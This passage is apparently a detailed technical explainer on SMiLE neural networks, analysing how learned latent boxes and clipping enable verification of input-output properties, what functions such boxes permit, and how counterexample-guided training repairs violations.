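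He ran the checks with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear, quadratic and mixed-integer programs, on an Apple M3 Pro laptop processor. The relaxed check had a limit of 300 seconds per run, and the exact checks presumably had the same. For the exact check of the SMiLE network, he added the backbone and the full clipping step to the solver's problem. For a plain network, he kept only the backbone and the head.

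| Check | Did it finish? | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Always, with the worst counterexample | Depended on the auxiliary models, not on the backbone |
| Exact, SMiLE network | Often, and even with a large backbone if the auxiliary models were linear. With a large backbone and ReLU auxiliary models, many runs found no solution at all | Rose considerably with the backbone |
| Exact, plain network | Less often than for the SMiLE network in most cases | Rose considerably with the backbone, and became intractable from the medium size on |

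The relaxed check works as designed, since the solver's problem is the same for a small backbone as for a large one. Most of the counterexamples the check found were genuine.

More surprisingly, the exact check often finished for the SMiLE network when it did not for the plain one. The SMiLE network adds two auxiliary models and a clipping step to the same backbone, which gives the solver a larger problem. Francobaldi takes this result to suggest that simple auxiliary models make exact verification easier as well. This is probably because the box limits the embedding from the start. A mixed-integer solver discards a group of on/off patterns once it can show that none of them would produce a worse violation than the worst found so far. For a plain network, the solver's early estimates of what the backbone can produce are very loose, so it can discard few patterns. In a SMiLE network, the linear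 bounds cap these estimates, however loose they are. ReLU auxiliary models weaken this advantage because the solver must then also try on/off patterns to work out the bounds.

All three checks had to find the worst violation, which is more than a yes-or-no answer requires. Francobaldi distinguishes runs that reached the time limit with a solution from runs that reached it without one. A run that had a solution may already have found a violation, which would prove that the property fails, even though the run counts as unfinished. Because the networks had not learned to obey the properties, the relaxed runs ended in counterexamples, so they provide little evidence of how long it takes to prove that a property holds.

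### What dedicated verifiers can do

Francobaldi concludes from this comparison that enforcing even linear constraints becomes infeasible for standard networks without a SMiLE architecture. The experiment is too narrow to support this, because it shows only that one general-purpose solver, given a direct encoding of the network, performs poorly on networks that are small by the standards of the field. In 2017, Reluplex already proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs.

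The largest backbone also has far fewer possible on/off patterns than its 72 ReLUs suggest. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line in the input plane, and k lines cut a plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces. Within each piece the next layer is again affine in the inputs until its own ReLUs switch, so the same formula applies. For layers of 8, 16, 32 and 16 ReLUs this gives

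37 × 137 × 529 × 137 ≈ 370 million

patterns at most, compared with 2⁷², or about 5 · 10²¹. A verifier that works by dividing up the input region could exploit this.

Most successful modern verifiers use a technique called CROWN instead of running a general solver on the whole network. CROWN propagates linear expressions in the inputs through the network, whereas interval arithmetic propagates only ranges. For x + (−x), it adds the coefficients 1 and −1 and gets exactly zero. If a ReLU's input z may be positive or negative, CROWN cannot represent the ReLU exactly, so it encloses it between two straight lines. The lower line is αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. A version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient descent to make the final bounds as tight as it can. It then applies the corner rule to the region of permitted inputs to get a numerical bound.

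If the bound is too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem by dividing the input region or by fixing a ReLU as on or off, then calculates new bounds for each part. This is called branch and bound, and verifiers can process many parts at once on a graphics processor. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the past two rounds of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

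α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, who added a procedure that cuts away parts of the input region during the search. (Their clipping takes place only during the proof and has nothing to do with the clipping step in a SMiLE network.) For example, if a subproblem covers inputs in [0, 1] × [0, 1] and only those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 still matter, the verifier can shrink the region to [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] with a short formula. The smaller region tightens the bounds of every layer. In some cases this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

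Zhou and colleagues also tested Gurobi, the solver in Francobaldi's comparison, on one step of this procedure. Their own method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, over 880 times as long, even though they stopped it after ten iterations. The bounds were about equally accurate. Part of the gap comes from the hardware, and the test covers only one step of a proof. Still, it suggests that Francobaldi's runtimes for plain networks reflect the solver more than the networks. Zhou and colleagues also describe a network with hidden layers of 4096, 2048 and 100 units, for which updating all the bounds in one subproblem takes 0.3 seconds with their method and can take 10 seconds without it.

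A fairer test would run such a verifier on the same networks and properties. It could include the SMiLE networks, because clipping needs only ReLUs, additions and subtractions. LeCates and Wu list all three among the operations that Luna, their implementation of α-CROWN, supports. The networks have only two inputs and 72 ReLUs, so a dedicated verifier would probably finish many of the exact checks that Gurobi did not.

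The case for the relaxed check is stronger for two-input properties. Francobaldi notes that VNN-COMP covers only single-input properties and that verifiers for two-input properties have only recently begun to appear. These verifiers typically place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. An α-CROWN tool could in principle do the same by writing the second input as x′ + d, with a small range for d. But to check a global property, the tool would have to cover every x′ in the domain, and for an input with hundreds of dimensions it may have to examine an enormous number of parts.

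Even fast checks add up during training, because the original SMiLE method searches for a counterexample after every weight update. A one-minute check would add about a week to a training run of 10,000 updates. The relaxed check can also be slow if the auxiliary models are complicated, but enlarging the backbone does not slow the check.

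## Which functions the boxes still allow

A network that passes the relaxed check satisfies its property for every embedding in every box, which is more than the property requires. This stricter condition rules out some functions that have the property. Francobaldi and colleagues concede that ignoring the backbone "may result in over-enforcement", but they do not identify which functions are lost. Francobaldi does so for monotonicity in his dissertation. The other limits described here are not in the SMiLE publications, but they follow from the check's published formulas.

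Single-input properties often cost nothing. Two-input properties cost a great deal, because the backbone can then move the output only within the property's tolerance.

### The image of a box

The safe region is the set of outputs that satisfy R. A network passes the check for a single-input property if, for every input that Q covers, the head maps the whole box into the safe region.

An affine head turns a box into a particular kind of shape. Let m be the midpoint of the box, rᵢ half the width of its i-th interval, and wᵢ the list of weights with which component i enters the outputs. The head then produces exactly the points

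*g*(m) + t₁r₁w₁ + … + tₙrₙwₙ, with each tᵢ between −1 and 1.

This shape is called a zonotope. With two outputs, two components give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Reversing the sign of every tᵢ gives the point directly opposite, so a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre *g*(m).

With constant bounds there is only one box, and so one zonotope, Z. Every output of the network lies in Z, so if the property applies to every input, Z must fit inside the safe region. A large enough backbone can approximate any continuous function whose values lie in Z, because each such value comes from some embedding in the box, and clipping leaves embeddings in the box unchanged. A constant box therefore excludes only the safe outputs that lie outside Z.

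For some properties Z can cover everything. If a single output must lie between two limits, the safe region is an interval and Z can be the same interval. The forecasting property is another case. The head shown earlier for two forecasts extends to four, with any limit Δ on the difference between consecutive values:

y₁ = z₁
y₂ = z₁ + Δ·z₂
y₃ = z₁ + Δ·z₂ + Δ·z₃
y₄ = z₁ + Δ·z₂ + Δ·z₃ + Δ·z₄

If z₁ ranges from −B to B and the other components from −1 to 1, the head produces every permitted forecast whose first value lies between −B and B. Four components are enough, and Francobaldi uses 32. This would explain why constant bounds did no worse than linear ones on his forecasting task. (His matrix version of the rule has −Δ in half of the limits where it needs +Δ. Taken literally, it would force every difference to equal Δ, so this must be a misprint.)

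### A triangle loses a third of its area

A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so no zonotope can fill it. To see how much Z can cover, we describe each point p of the triangle by its distances from the three sides, each divided by the triangle's height above that side. These fractions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, add up to 1. We write c for the centre of Z and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for its fractions. If p is in Z, so is its mirror image 2c − p. The mirror image must also lie in the triangle, so its fractions 2cᵢ − pᵢ can't be negative, which means pᵢ is at most 2cᵢ.

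Each of these limits cuts off a corner of the triangle. The corner is a copy of the whole triangle, shrunk by the factor 1 − 2cᵢ, so what remains is the fraction

1 − (1 − 2c₁)² − (1 − 2c₂)² − (1 − 2c₃)²

of the area. It is largest when all three cᵢ equal 1/3, and it is then 2/3. (The formula assumes that no cᵢ exceeds 1/2. If one does, Z can cover at most half of the triangle.)

Three components are enough to reach this limit. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), let every component range from 0 to 1 and take the head

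y₁ = (1 + z₁ − z₃)/3
y₂ = (z₂ + z₃)/3

Both outputs are at least 0 and their sum is at most 1, so the property holds. The image is a hexagon that covers two thirds of the triangle, and adding components cannot increase that share. With only two components, Z is a parallelogram, and the largest parallelogram in a triangle covers half of it. One example is the square from 0 to 1/2 in both outputs. A constant box can be placed so that the network reaches one corner, such as (1, 0), but no constant box lets it come near all three, because the limits 2c₁, 2c₂ and 2c₃ add up to only 2. The network therefore cannot produce some outputs near the corners, even if they match the data and satisfy the property.

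Francobaldi's synthetic benchmark can produce such triangles. For tasks with two outputs, he defines the safe region by three linear inequalities with random coefficients between −1 and 1. Most of these regions are open on one side, where a large enough zonotope can follow the edges across the full range of the outputs. By a short calculation, about one in seven of the non-empty regions is a closed triangle. The share in the benchmark may differ, because he chose six properties from a larger pool by difficulty. The two-thirds limit affects only his runs with constant bounds, and his main runs use linear bounds.

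The safe region for labels that exclude each other isn't convex, because it consists of all pairs of scores except those in which both are zero or higher. Z is convex, so a straight line must separate it from the forbidden quadrant. This means there are nonnegative weights α and β for which α·yⱼ + β·yₖ < 0 for every output the box allows. With a single forbidden pair, the network can still give every permitted answer (label j alone, label k alone or neither), but it loses some safe combinations of scores. If α = β, for example, a score of 5 for label j forces the score for label k below −5, so the network can't score j far above zero and k only just below it.

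### Bounds that follow the input

If the bounds depend on x, the zonotope can move and change size. It can then reach one corner of a triangle for some inputs and another corner for others. How freely it moves depends on the auxiliary models.

For a network with one output, let lo(x) and hi(x) be the smallest and largest outputs that its box allows at x. With linear auxiliary models, the corner rule makes both linear in x as long as no bounds flip. If some do, max(*l*ᵢ(x), *u*ᵢ(x)) replaces *u*ᵢ(x), and both functions acquire kinks. These can only bend lo downwards and hi upwards, so lo is concave and hi is convex.

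Suppose a property requires a positive output at x = −1 and x = 1 and a negative output at x = 0. The function x² − 0.5 meets all three requirements, but no SMiLE network with linear auxiliary models can pass the check for them, whatever its backbone. Passing requires lo(−1) and lo(1) to be positive. Because lo is concave, lo(0) is at least the average of these two values, so it is also positive and the output at 0 can't be negative. More generally, the set of inputs for which such a network is provably positive is convex, meaning that if it contains two inputs, it also contains every point on the straight line between them.

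One ReLU in each auxiliary model removes the obstacle. Since |x| = 2·max(0, x) − x, the models can compute

*l*(x) = |x| − 0.6 and *u*(x) = |x| − 0.4.

With the head *g*(z) = z, the output lies between 0.4 and 0.6 at both ends and between −0.6 and −0.4 in the middle.

Linear bounds suit the synthetic benchmark because each property there applies to a single convex region of inputs and requires the outputs to lie in a single convex region. A property with opposite requirements in alternating input regions would need nonlinear bounds.

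### A band no wider than the tolerance

In a two-input check, the solver can pair an input with itself and still choose two different embeddings from that input's box. Robustness, fairness and monotonicity all include such pairs. So if the outputs may differ by at most ε, a network can pass only if hi(x) − lo(x) ≤ ε at every input x.

The possible outputs thus form a band at most ε wide around some curve or surface. The auxiliary models and the head determine where the band lies, and the backbone determines only where the output falls within it.

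Francobaldi saw one effect of this limit in preliminary experiments. When training could repair violations only by changing the head, the boxes stayed large and the head became an almost constant function. The width of the band is the sum of the interval widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight aᵢ, so if the intervals are wide and fixed, only very small weights keep it below ε.

If the auxiliary models are linear and their bounds never flip, the middle of the band, (lo(x) + hi(x))/2, is a linear function of x, and the whole network stays within ε/2 of it. Even if bounds flip, the network stays within ε of *g*(*l*(x)), which is linear whenever the lower auxiliary model is. This is because each clipped component lies between *l*ᵢ(x) and the larger of *l*ᵢ(x) and *u*ᵢ(x), so the output can differ from *g*(*l*(x)) by at most the width of the band.

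Other pairs of inputs narrow the band further. For any two inputs that the property compares, the change in the midline plus the average width of the two bands must not exceed ε. A steeper midline therefore leaves less room for the backbone.

The function x³ between −1 and 1 shows what this can cost. Over a step of 0.1 it changes by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so it satisfies the robustness property with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.271. A SMiLE network with linear auxiliary models that do not flip still can't represent it:

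```
closest straight line to x³:         0.75x, which misses it by up to 0.25
allowance used by the slope:         0.1 · 0.75 = 0.075
width left for the band:             0.271 − 0.075 = 0.196
room on either side of the line:     0.098
remaining error:                     0.25 − 0.098 = 0.152
```

Whatever the slope, the network must differ from x³ by about 0.15 or more at some point. The true property would allow zero error, since x³ itself has it.

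### What the limit means for recognising digits

The digit benchmark uses linear auxiliary models and a backbone with six convolutional layers. The network outputs a raw score, which is positive if it classifies the image as a zero. The property requires that changing every pixel by at most δ changes the score by at most ε. At the largest ε tested, 1.25, the score always stays within 0.625 of a linear function of the 784 pixels, provided the bounds do not flip. The convolutional layers can therefore affect the class only where that linear function lies between −0.625 and 0.625.

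The competition between slope and width also applies here. If the band has the same width w everywhere and K is the sum of the absolute values of the midline's pixel weights, then

δ·K + w ≤ ε.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 1.25, a band that uses the full tolerance leaves K = 0, so the midline is constant. A band of width 0.25 leaves K = 10. Reducing δ to 0.01 at the same width would raise K to 100, so a weaker robustness requirement mainly benefits the linear part.

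Francobaldi and colleagues use the robustness guarantee to defend against manipulated images. If the score lies above ε or below −ε, no permitted change can reverse its sign, and the system certifies the prediction. Otherwise it warns the user. But the score and *g*(*l*(x)) differ by at most ε, so they have the same sign for every certified image. A plain linear classifier that used only the sign of *g*(*l*(x)) would thus give the same answers for those images.

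This holds whether or not any bounds flip. It means that, on the benchmark, the share of images the network both classifies correctly and certifies can't exceed the accuracy of the best linear classifier for the task. A deeper backbone may still improve the uncertified predictions.

### Fairness and small auxiliary networks

The auxiliary models in the fairness benchmarks each have a hidden layer of four ReLUs, so the midline can bend. The same argument as before bounds how far each network can differ from a much smaller one.

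| Task | Tolerance ε | The network stays within ε of |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, zero or not | 0.75 to 1.25 | A linear function |
| Reoffending | 0.2 to 1.0 | A network with 4 ReLUs |
| Law school admission | 1 to 5 | A network with 4 ReLUs |
| Crime rates | 0.02 to 0.10 | A network with 4 ReLUs |

For reoffending and law school admission, ε limits how far the raw score can differ from that of the four-ReLU network. The sigmoid function, whose slope is never more than 1/4, then converts the score into a probability. At the strictest tolerance for reoffending, 0.2, the two networks' predicted probabilities therefore differ by at most five percentage points. The loosest tolerance for law school admission is 5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into one above 99%, so the backbone may matter a great deal there.

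Fairness is also the clearest case of over-enforcement. A network that receives no information about race gives the same output when only race changes, so it satisfies the property with ε = 0, however complicated its dependence on the other features. The relaxed check would still reject it unless its band were narrow at every input, because the solver can pair one applicant with two different embeddings.

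A modified check could avoid this if the backbone received every feature except race and the auxiliary models received all the features. Two applicants who differ only in race would then have the same embedding before clipping. The solver could search for a single z and clip it to each applicant's box, so the outputs would differ only as far as the bounds differ. The boxes could then be wide without endangering the proof. The published method uses the same general check for all two-input properties and does not take advantage of the shared embedding.

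### Monotonicity leaves the backbone no role

Exact monotonicity requires that *f*(x′) ≤ *f*(x″) whenever x′ ≤ x″. The tolerance is zero, so the band must have zero width at every input. Each component must therefore have either no weight in the head or a box of zero width. The output then equals *g*(*l*(x)), and the backbone has no influence on it.

Francobaldi himself notes the central step of this argument. The solver could violate the exact property by choosing one input and two embeddings from its box, unless the head were constant over the box. He calls this requirement "an overly restrictive condition", so he allows a small fall and enforces *f*(x′) ≤ *f*(x″) + ε, with ε > 0. The rule covers every ordered pair, however far apart, so small falls cannot add up to put the output more than ε below its value at any smaller input.

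Francobaldi presents the tolerance as a way to help training reach zero violations. In this benchmark, it is also the only thing that lets the backbone have any effect. He does not give its value when he describes the experiment, so we can't tell how much freedom the backbone has. The conference version by Francobaldi and colleagues states the property without a tolerance and reports that every network reached zero violations. If the networks had literally reached zero violations of that property, the auxiliary models and the head alone would have produced every fitted curve.

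The auxiliary models could probably have fit the target curves without the backbone. Each has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, and the network has only one input, so each bound can have up to 32 kinks. The target curves have the form x + α·sin(ωx) for x between −10 and 10. In the dissertation ω is at most 1, which gives about three full waves. A bound with 32 kinks therefore has about ten for each wave, enough to follow the rising parts closely and stay flat where the target falls. A good fit on this benchmark is thus no evidence that the backbone, with its 160 ReLUs, contributed anything. Training the same networks with the backbone's output fixed at a constant would show whether it did.

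An engineer who wants a wider band could also use the template to require that x″ exceed x′ by at least s, which rules out comparing identical inputs. If the midline rises with slope k and the band has constant width w, the property can then hold exactly when w ≤ k·s. With a slope of 1 and s = 0.1, the backbone could move the output by up to 0.1. The guarantee would no longer exclude small drops in the output between inputs less than s apart, and the band would still need zero width wherever the midline was flat.

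### What theory says about computed intervals

Other researchers have asked what a network can represent if interval arithmetic has to prove its properties, and one result is encouraging. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that, for any continuous function F on a closed and bounded domain and any margin τ > 0, some ReLU network approximates F and interval arithmetic is nearly exact on that network. If F ranges from A to B over a box of inputs, the computed interval lies within [A − τ, B + τ] and contains [A + τ, B − τ]. The same network works for every box of inputs.

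The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2022), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the result to many other activation functions and used complexity theory to argue that constructing such networks is hard in general.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid requirement about those points that interval arithmetic can't prove. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, where one chooses the network to suit a margin that is already fixed. Here the network is fixed first, so one can choose a requirement too exact to prove given the imprecision left in the interval bounds.

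*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) examines when the computed range can be exact for functions made of flat pieces, the kind ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, methods that enclose each ReLU between straight lines can be exact in more cases than interval arithmetic can. With several inputs, every method that treats the ReLUs one at a time cannot give the exact range for some functions, including some that are convex and monotone.

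Only part of this carries over to a learned box. The imprecision in these theorems builds up as intervals pass through the layers, whereas a learned box sits in one layer and the solver ignores the layers before it, so none builds up. For a single output that must stay between two limits, a constant box allows every continuous function within those limits, without the special construction that interval arithmetic needs. A learned box can also fail on three points, as the example with linear bounds shows, but one ReLU per auxiliary model is enough to fix that example.

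The barrier for functions of several inputs doesn't apply to the auxiliary models either, because the solver represents their ReLUs exactly with 0-or-1 variables. If both auxiliary models compute the same piecewise linear function, the box has no width and the relaxed check is exact. SMiLE networks can therefore approximate any continuous function that satisfies a robustness property with some margin, if the auxiliary models can be as large as needed. In that case, though, the auxiliary models do the approximating, and every ReLU in them makes the solver's problem harder. Francobaldi and Lombardi designed the architecture to keep the auxiliary models much simpler than the backbone, and for two-input properties that simplicity limits what the whole network can compute.

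The way computed intervals shrink does not carry over to learned boxes. For a single input, interval arithmetic returns a single number, because a range of width zero stays at width zero through every layer. For a small region of inputs, it returns a range that tightens as the region gets smaller. Given enough time, a verifier can therefore prove a two-input property to within any positive tolerance by splitting the domain into ever smaller pieces. Splitting does not narrow a learned box, because the box's width at x is the same whether the solver is given x alone or the whole domain. The limit of ε on the band comes from this fixed width, so the theorems on interval arithmetic contain no similar limit.

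## Training until no counterexample is left

Ordinary training does nothing to keep forbidden outputs out of a network's boxes, so a SMiLE network trained that way often fails the relaxed check. SMiLE therefore makes the check part of training. A solver searches for a counterexample, the training algorithm changes some weights to remove it, and the two steps repeat until the solver proves that none is left. The algorithm has to remove false counterexamples as well as real ones, because the relaxed check cannot prove the property while any counterexample remains.

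### Search and repair for single-input properties

For single-input properties, Francobaldi divides training into three phases:

```
pretraining    repeat:  one gradient step on the prediction error

training       repeat:  one gradient step on the prediction error
                        search for the strongest counterexample
                        if there is one, repair the head

final repair   repeat:  search for the strongest counterexample
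                        if there is one, repair the head
               until none is left or the iteration limit is reached
```

The gradient steps train every part of the network, but the repair changes only the head. The algorithm keeps the counterexample's embedding fixed and looks for the smallest change to the head, measured by the sum of squared changes to its weights and constants, that makes the output for this embedding acceptable. This problem does not involve the backbone or the auxiliary models. For linear inequalities, it is a quadratic program. For labels that exclude each other, the solver must also decide which label of a forbidden pair to suppress, which adds binary variables.

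In the second phase, Francobaldi and Lombardi make only one repair after each gradient step, to save time. Other counterexamples can survive, and the next gradient step may undo the repair, so the third phase has to remove any that remain. In the synthetic benchmark, 4,000 training examples in batches of 128 give 32 gradient steps per pass through the data. With up to 1,000 passes, training one network can still take up to 32,000 searches for counterexamples, although it stops early if the error on held-out data no longer improves.

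Before training starts, Francobaldi also replaces any label in the training data that breaks the property with the nearest value that satisfies it. Otherwise the gradient steps would keep moving the network towards outputs that the repairs then rule out.

### Repairing the small network

The small network from the earlier sections, with the embedding (t, t) and the head y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, illustrates a repair. Its output must not exceed 2, but the relaxed check gives an output of 2.5 at the corner (1, 0) of the network's latent box.

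If an embedding z exceeds a single limit on the output by v, the smallest repair has a simple formula. It lowers each weight aᵢ by v·zᵢ/s and the constant by v/s, where s = 1 + z₁² + … + zₙ². Here v = 0.5 and s = 2, so the first weight and the constant each fall by 0.25:

y = 1.75·z₁ − z₂ + 0.25

The worst corner now gives exactly 2, which proves the property. But the network's real outputs have changed from t + 0.5 to 0.75t + 0.25, which is lower by 0.25 at t = 0 and by 0.5 at t = 1. If t is uniform on [0, 1], the mean squared change is about 0.146. None of the original outputs exceeded 1.5, so the repair removed a violation that could never have occurred. This over-enforcement is severe. If t + 0.5 was the correct answer, a network that always returned 1 would have a mean squared error of only about 0.083.

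The loss is avoidable in this case. The head y = 1.5·z₁ − 0.5·z₂ + 0.5 also reaches exactly 2 at the worst corner, and for real embeddings it returns t + 0.5, as the original did. The repair did not find this head because it minimizes only the change in weights and does not use the data. If the backbone and the box stay fixed, alternating small gradient steps on the data with repairs moves the head towards these weights.

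If a repair lowers accuracy during the second phase, later gradient steps can recover the loss. The final phase has no gradient steps, so any accuracy lost to a repair there is not recovered. It is therefore better to reach the final phase with as few violations as possible.

### Choosing a strong counterexample

A repair can use any counterexample, but a weak one achieves little. If the solver had returned the embedding (0.8, 0), where the output is 2.1, the repair would have lowered the output at the corner (1, 0) only from 2.5 to about 2.39, and the solver would have had to search again.

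Francobaldi and Lombardi define the strength of a counterexample as the size of the smallest change needed to cure it. Using this definition directly would put one optimisation problem inside another, because the solver would have to find the embedding whose smallest cure is largest. They simplify the inner problem by counting only changes to the head's constants. Such a change shifts the output by the same amount for every embedding, so the strength becomes the smallest shift that cures the counterexample.

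For a single linear inequality c·y ≤ d, this shift has a closed form. If c·y exceeds d by v, the shift is −v·c/‖c‖², where ‖c‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose two consecutive forecasts are 1.0 and 0.7, and the first may exceed the second by at most 0.1. Then v is 0.2, and the smallest shift that satisfies the inequality lowers the first forecast by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1.

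The published search drops the factor c/‖c‖² and adds up the excesses v over all the inequalities. The total is still zero exactly when no counterexample exists, so the proof is unaffected, but the ranking of counterexamples depends on how the engineer writes the property. For example, writing y ≤ 2 as 10y ≤ 20 multiplies the excess by ten. Scaling every inequality so that ‖c‖ = 1 would remove this dependence.

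For two labels that exclude each other, the strength is the smaller of the two scores, which the search described earlier already maximises.

### Why a short queue is enough

A repair can bring back an old violation, so the algorithm keeps a queue of recent counterexamples and repairs the head for all of them at once. When the queue is full, the algorithm removes the oldest counterexample. A longer queue would use more memory and make each repair harder to compute. Francobaldi and Lombardi needed to store only one counterexample for linear properties and ten for exclusive labels.

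With a queue of one, repairing one violation can make another worse. Suppose the small network's output must also stay above zero. The original head breaks both limits within its box, with 2.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 1). Repairing the upper limit, as before, lowers the output at (0, 1) to −0.75. Repairing that raises the output at (1, 0) to 2.375. Each repair partly undoes the one before, but each round leaves a quarter of the previous violation, and after about ten rounds the remaining violation is below one millionth. A queue of two repairs both corners in one step and gives the head 1.5·z₁ − 0.5·z₂ + 0.5, which happens to be the head that leaves the real outputs unchanged.

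Francobaldi and Lombardi have not analysed whether the repairs always converge. For linear properties, we have good reason to expect convergence in the final phase, when the boxes no longer change. Each counterexample then places linear inequalities on the head's weights, so the heads that pass the check form a convex set. Moving to the nearest head that satisfies one counterexample's inequalities brings the weights closer to every head that passes. At least one such head exists if the safe region is not empty, because a head with zero weights and a safe constant output always passes. The repairs therefore cannot move the weights away from a solution, even if the algorithm keeps only the latest counterexample. They may still need infinitely many steps to reach a solution exactly, and the head they approach may predict badly.

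This argument fails for mutually exclusive labels. One head may pass by suppressing label j and another by suppressing label k, while a head halfway between them predicts both. A repair that moves towards the first head can move away from the second, so successive repairs may not approach a common solution. This may be why the labelling benchmark needed a longer queue.

### Why repairing the head fails for two inputs

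A two-input property compares the network's outputs on two inputs. Changing the head's constant shifts both outputs equally and leaves their difference unchanged, so a repair can only shrink or rebalance the head's weights.

Take the earlier rule that the small network's output may change by at most 0.2 when t changes by at most 0.1. The network obeys it, but the relaxed check finds a difference of 3. Two repairs of the head follow:

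| Head | Worst pair of embeddings | Difference | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 | t + 0.5 |
| 0.6z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5 | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 | t + 0.5 |
| 0.2z₁ + 0.5 | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2t + 0.5 |

The first repair does not change the real output, but the second removes four fifths of its variation, leaving the network close to constant. Unlike the damage in the single-input example, this loss lasts as long as the box stays the same. Every head that passes must have |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 0.2, so more training on the data cannot restore a slope of 1.

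This explains the near-constant heads in Francobaldi's preliminary experiments. The boxes have to shrink, but training for accuracy alone does not shrink them, because a wide box constrains the backbone less. To shrink them, the repair could change the auxiliary models along with the head. The exact problem would then contain products of unknowns, since each head weight multiplies a bound that is also changing, and the clipping step would add binary variables. Francobaldi found that solvers could not handle this problem.

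He and his colleagues therefore replaced the exact repair with gradient steps. The new procedure has the same three phases, but different work happens in each:

```
pretraining    repeat:  one gradient step on four prediction errors
                        and a penalty on misplaced bounds

training       repeat:  if no stored counterexample still fails,
                          search for a new one
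                        one gradient step on the prediction error,
                          the penalty on misplaced bounds,
                          and λ times the violation
                        raise λ in proportion to the violation

final repair   repeat:  search for a counterexample
                        if the solver proves there is none, stop
                        repair the head and the auxiliary models
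```

### Pretraining along every path

The first difficulty is that ordinary initial weights tend to produce flipped bounds. In the single-input method, pretraining reduces only the error of the finished network. When Francobaldi and colleagues tried this for two-input properties, training regularly failed.

Their new pretraining loss adds up the prediction errors of four different routes to the output:

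- the full network, with clipping
- the head applied to the unclipped embedding *h*(x)
- the head applied to the lower bounds *l*(x)
- the head applied to the upper bounds *u*(x)

The last three routes skip the clipping step, so the backbone and both auxiliary models receive a gradient from every example, even where the bounds have flipped.

A further term penalises misplaced bounds. For each component it adds

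max(0, *l*ᵢ(x) − zᵢ) + max(0, zᵢ − *u*ᵢ(x)),

where zᵢ is the unclipped embedding, and a fixed factor λ_box multiplies the total. The term is zero when the embedding lies inside its box. If the bounds have flipped to 0.8 and 0.6, no value of zᵢ can satisfy both, and the penalty is at least 0.2 whatever the backbone does. Its gradient then pushes the lower bound down, the upper bound up, or both. If the bounds are in order but the embedding lies outside them, the gradient moves the embedding and the nearest bound towards each other.

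Pretraining takes up a substantial part of the schedule. Francobaldi and colleagues used as many passes through the data for pretraining as for the main training phase, 20 each on the digit benchmark and 50 each on the fairness benchmark.

They illustrate the effect with a network that learns x³ while keeping its slope to at most half the steepest slope of x³. After pretraining, all the routes give nearly the same curve and hardly any bounds have flipped. Here the embedding is a single number that the head returns unchanged, so similar predictions from both bounds do mean a narrow box.

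When there are several latent components, the lower and upper bounds can give similar predictions even if the box is very wide. For example, if the head is 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 2, the lower bounds and the upper bounds both give 0.5, but the output over the whole box ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. Because the weights have opposite signs, the widths cancel in the two predictions that pretraining uses but add up in the check. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that the boxes are narrow enough for a two-input property, and the main phase has to narrow them where necessary.

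### Raising the price of a violation

In the main phase, the loss has three parts: the prediction error, the penalty on misplaced bounds, and the violation of the current counterexample multiplied by a factor λ. For a property that keeps the difference y′ − y″ between ε₁ and ε₂, the violation is

max(0, ε₁ − (y′ − y″), (y′ − y″) − ε₂).

A fixed λ would be hard to choose. If it is too small, training accepts the violation for the sake of accuracy. If it is too large, the network gives up accuracy unnecessarily. Dual ascent adjusts λ during training. It starts at zero, and after each gradient step the algorithm raises it by an amount proportional to the remaining violation. (The conference paper's text names λ_box as the factor that changes, but its algorithm updates λ, which it calls λ_prop.)

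A case with one unknown shows the mechanism. Suppose the prediction error is (k − 1)², where k is the slope of the output, and the property requires k ≤ 0.2. For a given λ, the loss (k − 1)² + λ·max(0, k − 0.2) is smallest at k = 1 − λ/2, as long as that exceeds 0.2. If λ rises each time by half the violation, the first rounds are:

```
λ          slope k     violation
0          1           0.8
0.4        0.8         0.6
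0.7        0.65        0.45
0.925      0.5375      0.3375
```

The factor approaches 1.6, the value at which the accurate slope stops being worthwhile. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining violation, so it becomes small but never reaches zero. Francobaldi and colleagues report the same pattern on a larger scale, where the main phase usually leaves only modest violations but rarely removes all of them.

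The violation is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. When training fixes one counterexample and the solver finds another, λ starts at the value it reached for the old one. Late in training, the prediction error may therefore count for much less than it did at the beginning.

The gradual approach accounts for both accuracy and the violation in a single gradient step. In the single-input method, a gradient step moves the head out of the permitted region and a repair moves it back, so the weights zigzag. Francobaldi and colleagues say that the gradual approach converges faster and needs far fewer searches.

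### Storing corners instead of numbers

The algorithm saves searches only if it can use one counterexample for many gradient steps. If it stored the counterexample's embeddings as fixed numbers, a tiny change to the auxiliary models would often invalidate the counterexample.

In the example with the difference of 3, one input in the worst pair has z₁ at its upper bound. If training lowered this bound from 1 to 0.999, the stored embedding (1, 0) would no longer lie in the box, and the counterexample would count as resolved. The solver would then find almost the same counterexample at (0.999, 0), with a difference of 2.998, and training would consist mostly of such searches.

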